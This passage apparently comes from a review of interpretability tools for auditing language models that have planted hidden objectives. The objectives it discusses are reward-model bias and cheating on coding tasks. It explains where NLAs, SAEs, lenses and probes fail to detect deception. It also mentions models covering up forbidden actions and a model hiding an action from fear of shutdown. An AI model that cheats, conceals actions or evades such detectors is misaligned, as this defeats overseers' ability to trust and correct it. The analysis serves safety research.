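- When it could search all the training data, adding an NLA made success more likely.
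- When it could search only the pretraining data, it usually found the Oxford documents almost immediately, and the NLA didn't help.
- SAEs didn't reliably help in any condition. They had entries for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea of reward-model bias.

This is a much fairer test than the 18 claims, but it has a weakness. The NLA started as a copy of the target model, so its own weights already contained information about the Oxford study. When it describes a chocolate recipe as a known reward-model bias, it may have decoded only "chocolate in a recipe" from the activation and supplied the rest from its weights. That would still be a useful discovery in an audit, since the target also learned whatever the copy had learned before NLA training, but it would be weaker evidence that the target was representing reward models when it wrote the recipe. Running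 the same NLA on activations from a clean version of Haiku would help separate the two explanations.

The other weakness is the choice of layer. The researchers trained the NLA at a layer where earlier work on the same model had found a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs from a later layer mentioned specific biases but not reward models. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose.

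*Verbalizable Representations* tests the Jacobian lens on a similar model and reports that "reward" and "bias" appear among its top 25 words even for questions like "What is 17 times 23?" Neither word appears when the Jacobian lens is applied to a model without the planted objective, or when the logit lens is applied to the misaligned model.

The paper's other planted case shows how easily an auditor could over-interpret such words. The researchers trained a model on documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then used reinforcement learning on such tasks, during which the model learned to cheat. On 40 ordinary coding requests, the lens showed words like "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" at the start of the reply, and almost never did so for a clean model. But many of these words already appeared before the reinforcement learning, when the model had only been trained on the documents.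 Reinforcement learning strengthened the signal and later safety training weakened it, so the signal does carry some information about the model's disposition. However, an auditor who saw only the words might not be able to tell a model that cheats from one that was only trained on documents about cheating.

### What a null result is worth

Auditors would often like to report that they looked for deception and found none. How much this is worth depends on how often the method finds deception that is there. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective, and a method raises a false alarm for 5% of innocent models. If it detects 60% of hidden objectives, finding nothing lowers the probability to

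$$\frac{0.1\times0.4}{0.1\times0.4 + 0.9\times0.95} \approx 4.5\%.$$

If it detects 95%, the probability falls to about 0.6%. For real hidden objectives nobody knows the detection rate, but the studies above show some of the ways in which each method can miss something:

| Method | What could explain a null result | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Deception probe | The lie differs from those in the training data | Probes that ranked lies above true answers when the prompt changed |
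| SAE | The dictionary has no entry for the concept | No entry for reward-model bias |
| Jacobian lens | The concept takes several tokens, or the averaged derivatives are too noisy | Intermediate steps that later versions of the lens reveal |
| NLA | The researchers chose the wrong layer or tokens, or the model can't put the information into words | No mention of reward models at a later layer |

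In the blackmail scenario, the NLA also detected test awareness less often than Opus 4.6 stated it. Part of the reason is that a sample of 50 random tokens from a response of several thousand can easily miss the relevant passage. But even at tokens right next to the model's statement, the descriptions didn't mention a test. A null result from a few dozen tokens is therefore weak evidence that the model was unaware of being tested.

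Null results from the Jacobian lens are already becoming more informative. In October 2026, Ayonrinde and Lindsey described a version called the J++ lens in *Circuits Updates*. It sorts the activations at each layer into clusters, calculates a separate matrix for each cluster and combines the matrices with learned weights, which mostly discard clusters that give poor readings. It also includes the R-lens's changes to the derivatives. In their tests, it found the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than either earlier lens. Some of the Jacobian lens's null results must therefore have been misses, and reducing them took a few trained parameters.

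The lens may still miss deception that has become routine. *Verbalizable Representations* finds that models do a lot of automatic processing outside the directions the lens reads, and warns that a well-practiced misaligned behavior might work the same way. NLAs may have a similar limit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mention hidden triggers that a model may be unable to describe, even though researchers can detect them in its activations by other means. Null results from two methods that both depend on what a model can put into words are therefore weaker evidence than null results from an NLA and a probe, which are less likely to miss the same things.

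### Judging methods by their usefulness

If nobody can check what a model represents, researchers can still judge a reading by whether it helps rather than whether it is true. Neel Nanda, Lewis Smith and other members of Google DeepMind's interpretability team took this position in December 2025, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. They had shifted from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely to working on problems that bear directly on the safety of advanced AI. To measure progress, they use proxy tasks, which stand in for the real problem and have checkable results. They also recommend starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting, probing or reading the model's written reasoning, and designing new ones only after these have failed.

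In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Anthropic's team now also favors research likely to affect safety work immediately or within six to 18 months. One reason is that models' written reasoning has become less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve many more problems than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Another reason is that AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what the models were thinking.

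Usefulness is a good standard for detectors and for methods that suggest hypotheses. By that standard, the NLA deserves credit for the language-switching case even though many of its detailed claims are false. The standard also settles some arguments about complexity, because a method with billions of parameters has to be useful enough to justify choosing it over a probe or a direct question. To test whether a model is aware of being tested, one could ask it, "Is the preceding transcript from an evaluation?" Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that this is a worse measure, since the model could work out the answer only when asked, or lie. Those objections are reasonable, but it would still be worth knowing how often the model's answers differ from the NLA's readings.

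*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that scores on such tasks displace the aim of understanding. Interpretability methods are resource-intensive and have to compete with methods that never look inside the model, so work survives if it scores well, whether or not it explains anything. The post considers NLAs a failure by both standards, because nobody can trace a description to a part of the activation, and the verbalizer may invent the thoughts it is supposed to monitor.

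That seems too harsh on NLAs, given what investigators found with them in Opus 4.6's training data. The objection is stronger where an investigation ends with the reading. If an investigator asks why a model covered up a forbidden action, and the NLA's reading is that the model feared being shut down, the explanation may be useful in the sense that people accept it and act on it. It could still be false, and there may be no later event that would expose the mistake.

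Planted objectives are the obvious substitute, but they are a biased sample. In both cases above, researchers created the objective partly by training the model on documents that describe it in plain English. The model had therefore learned words for what it was doing, which is when verbalizers and the Jacobian lens work best. An objective that emerged from reinforcement learning might not be described anywhere in the training data. A fairer test would include models that learned to misbehave from rewards alone, and would use their actions to establish the ground truth.
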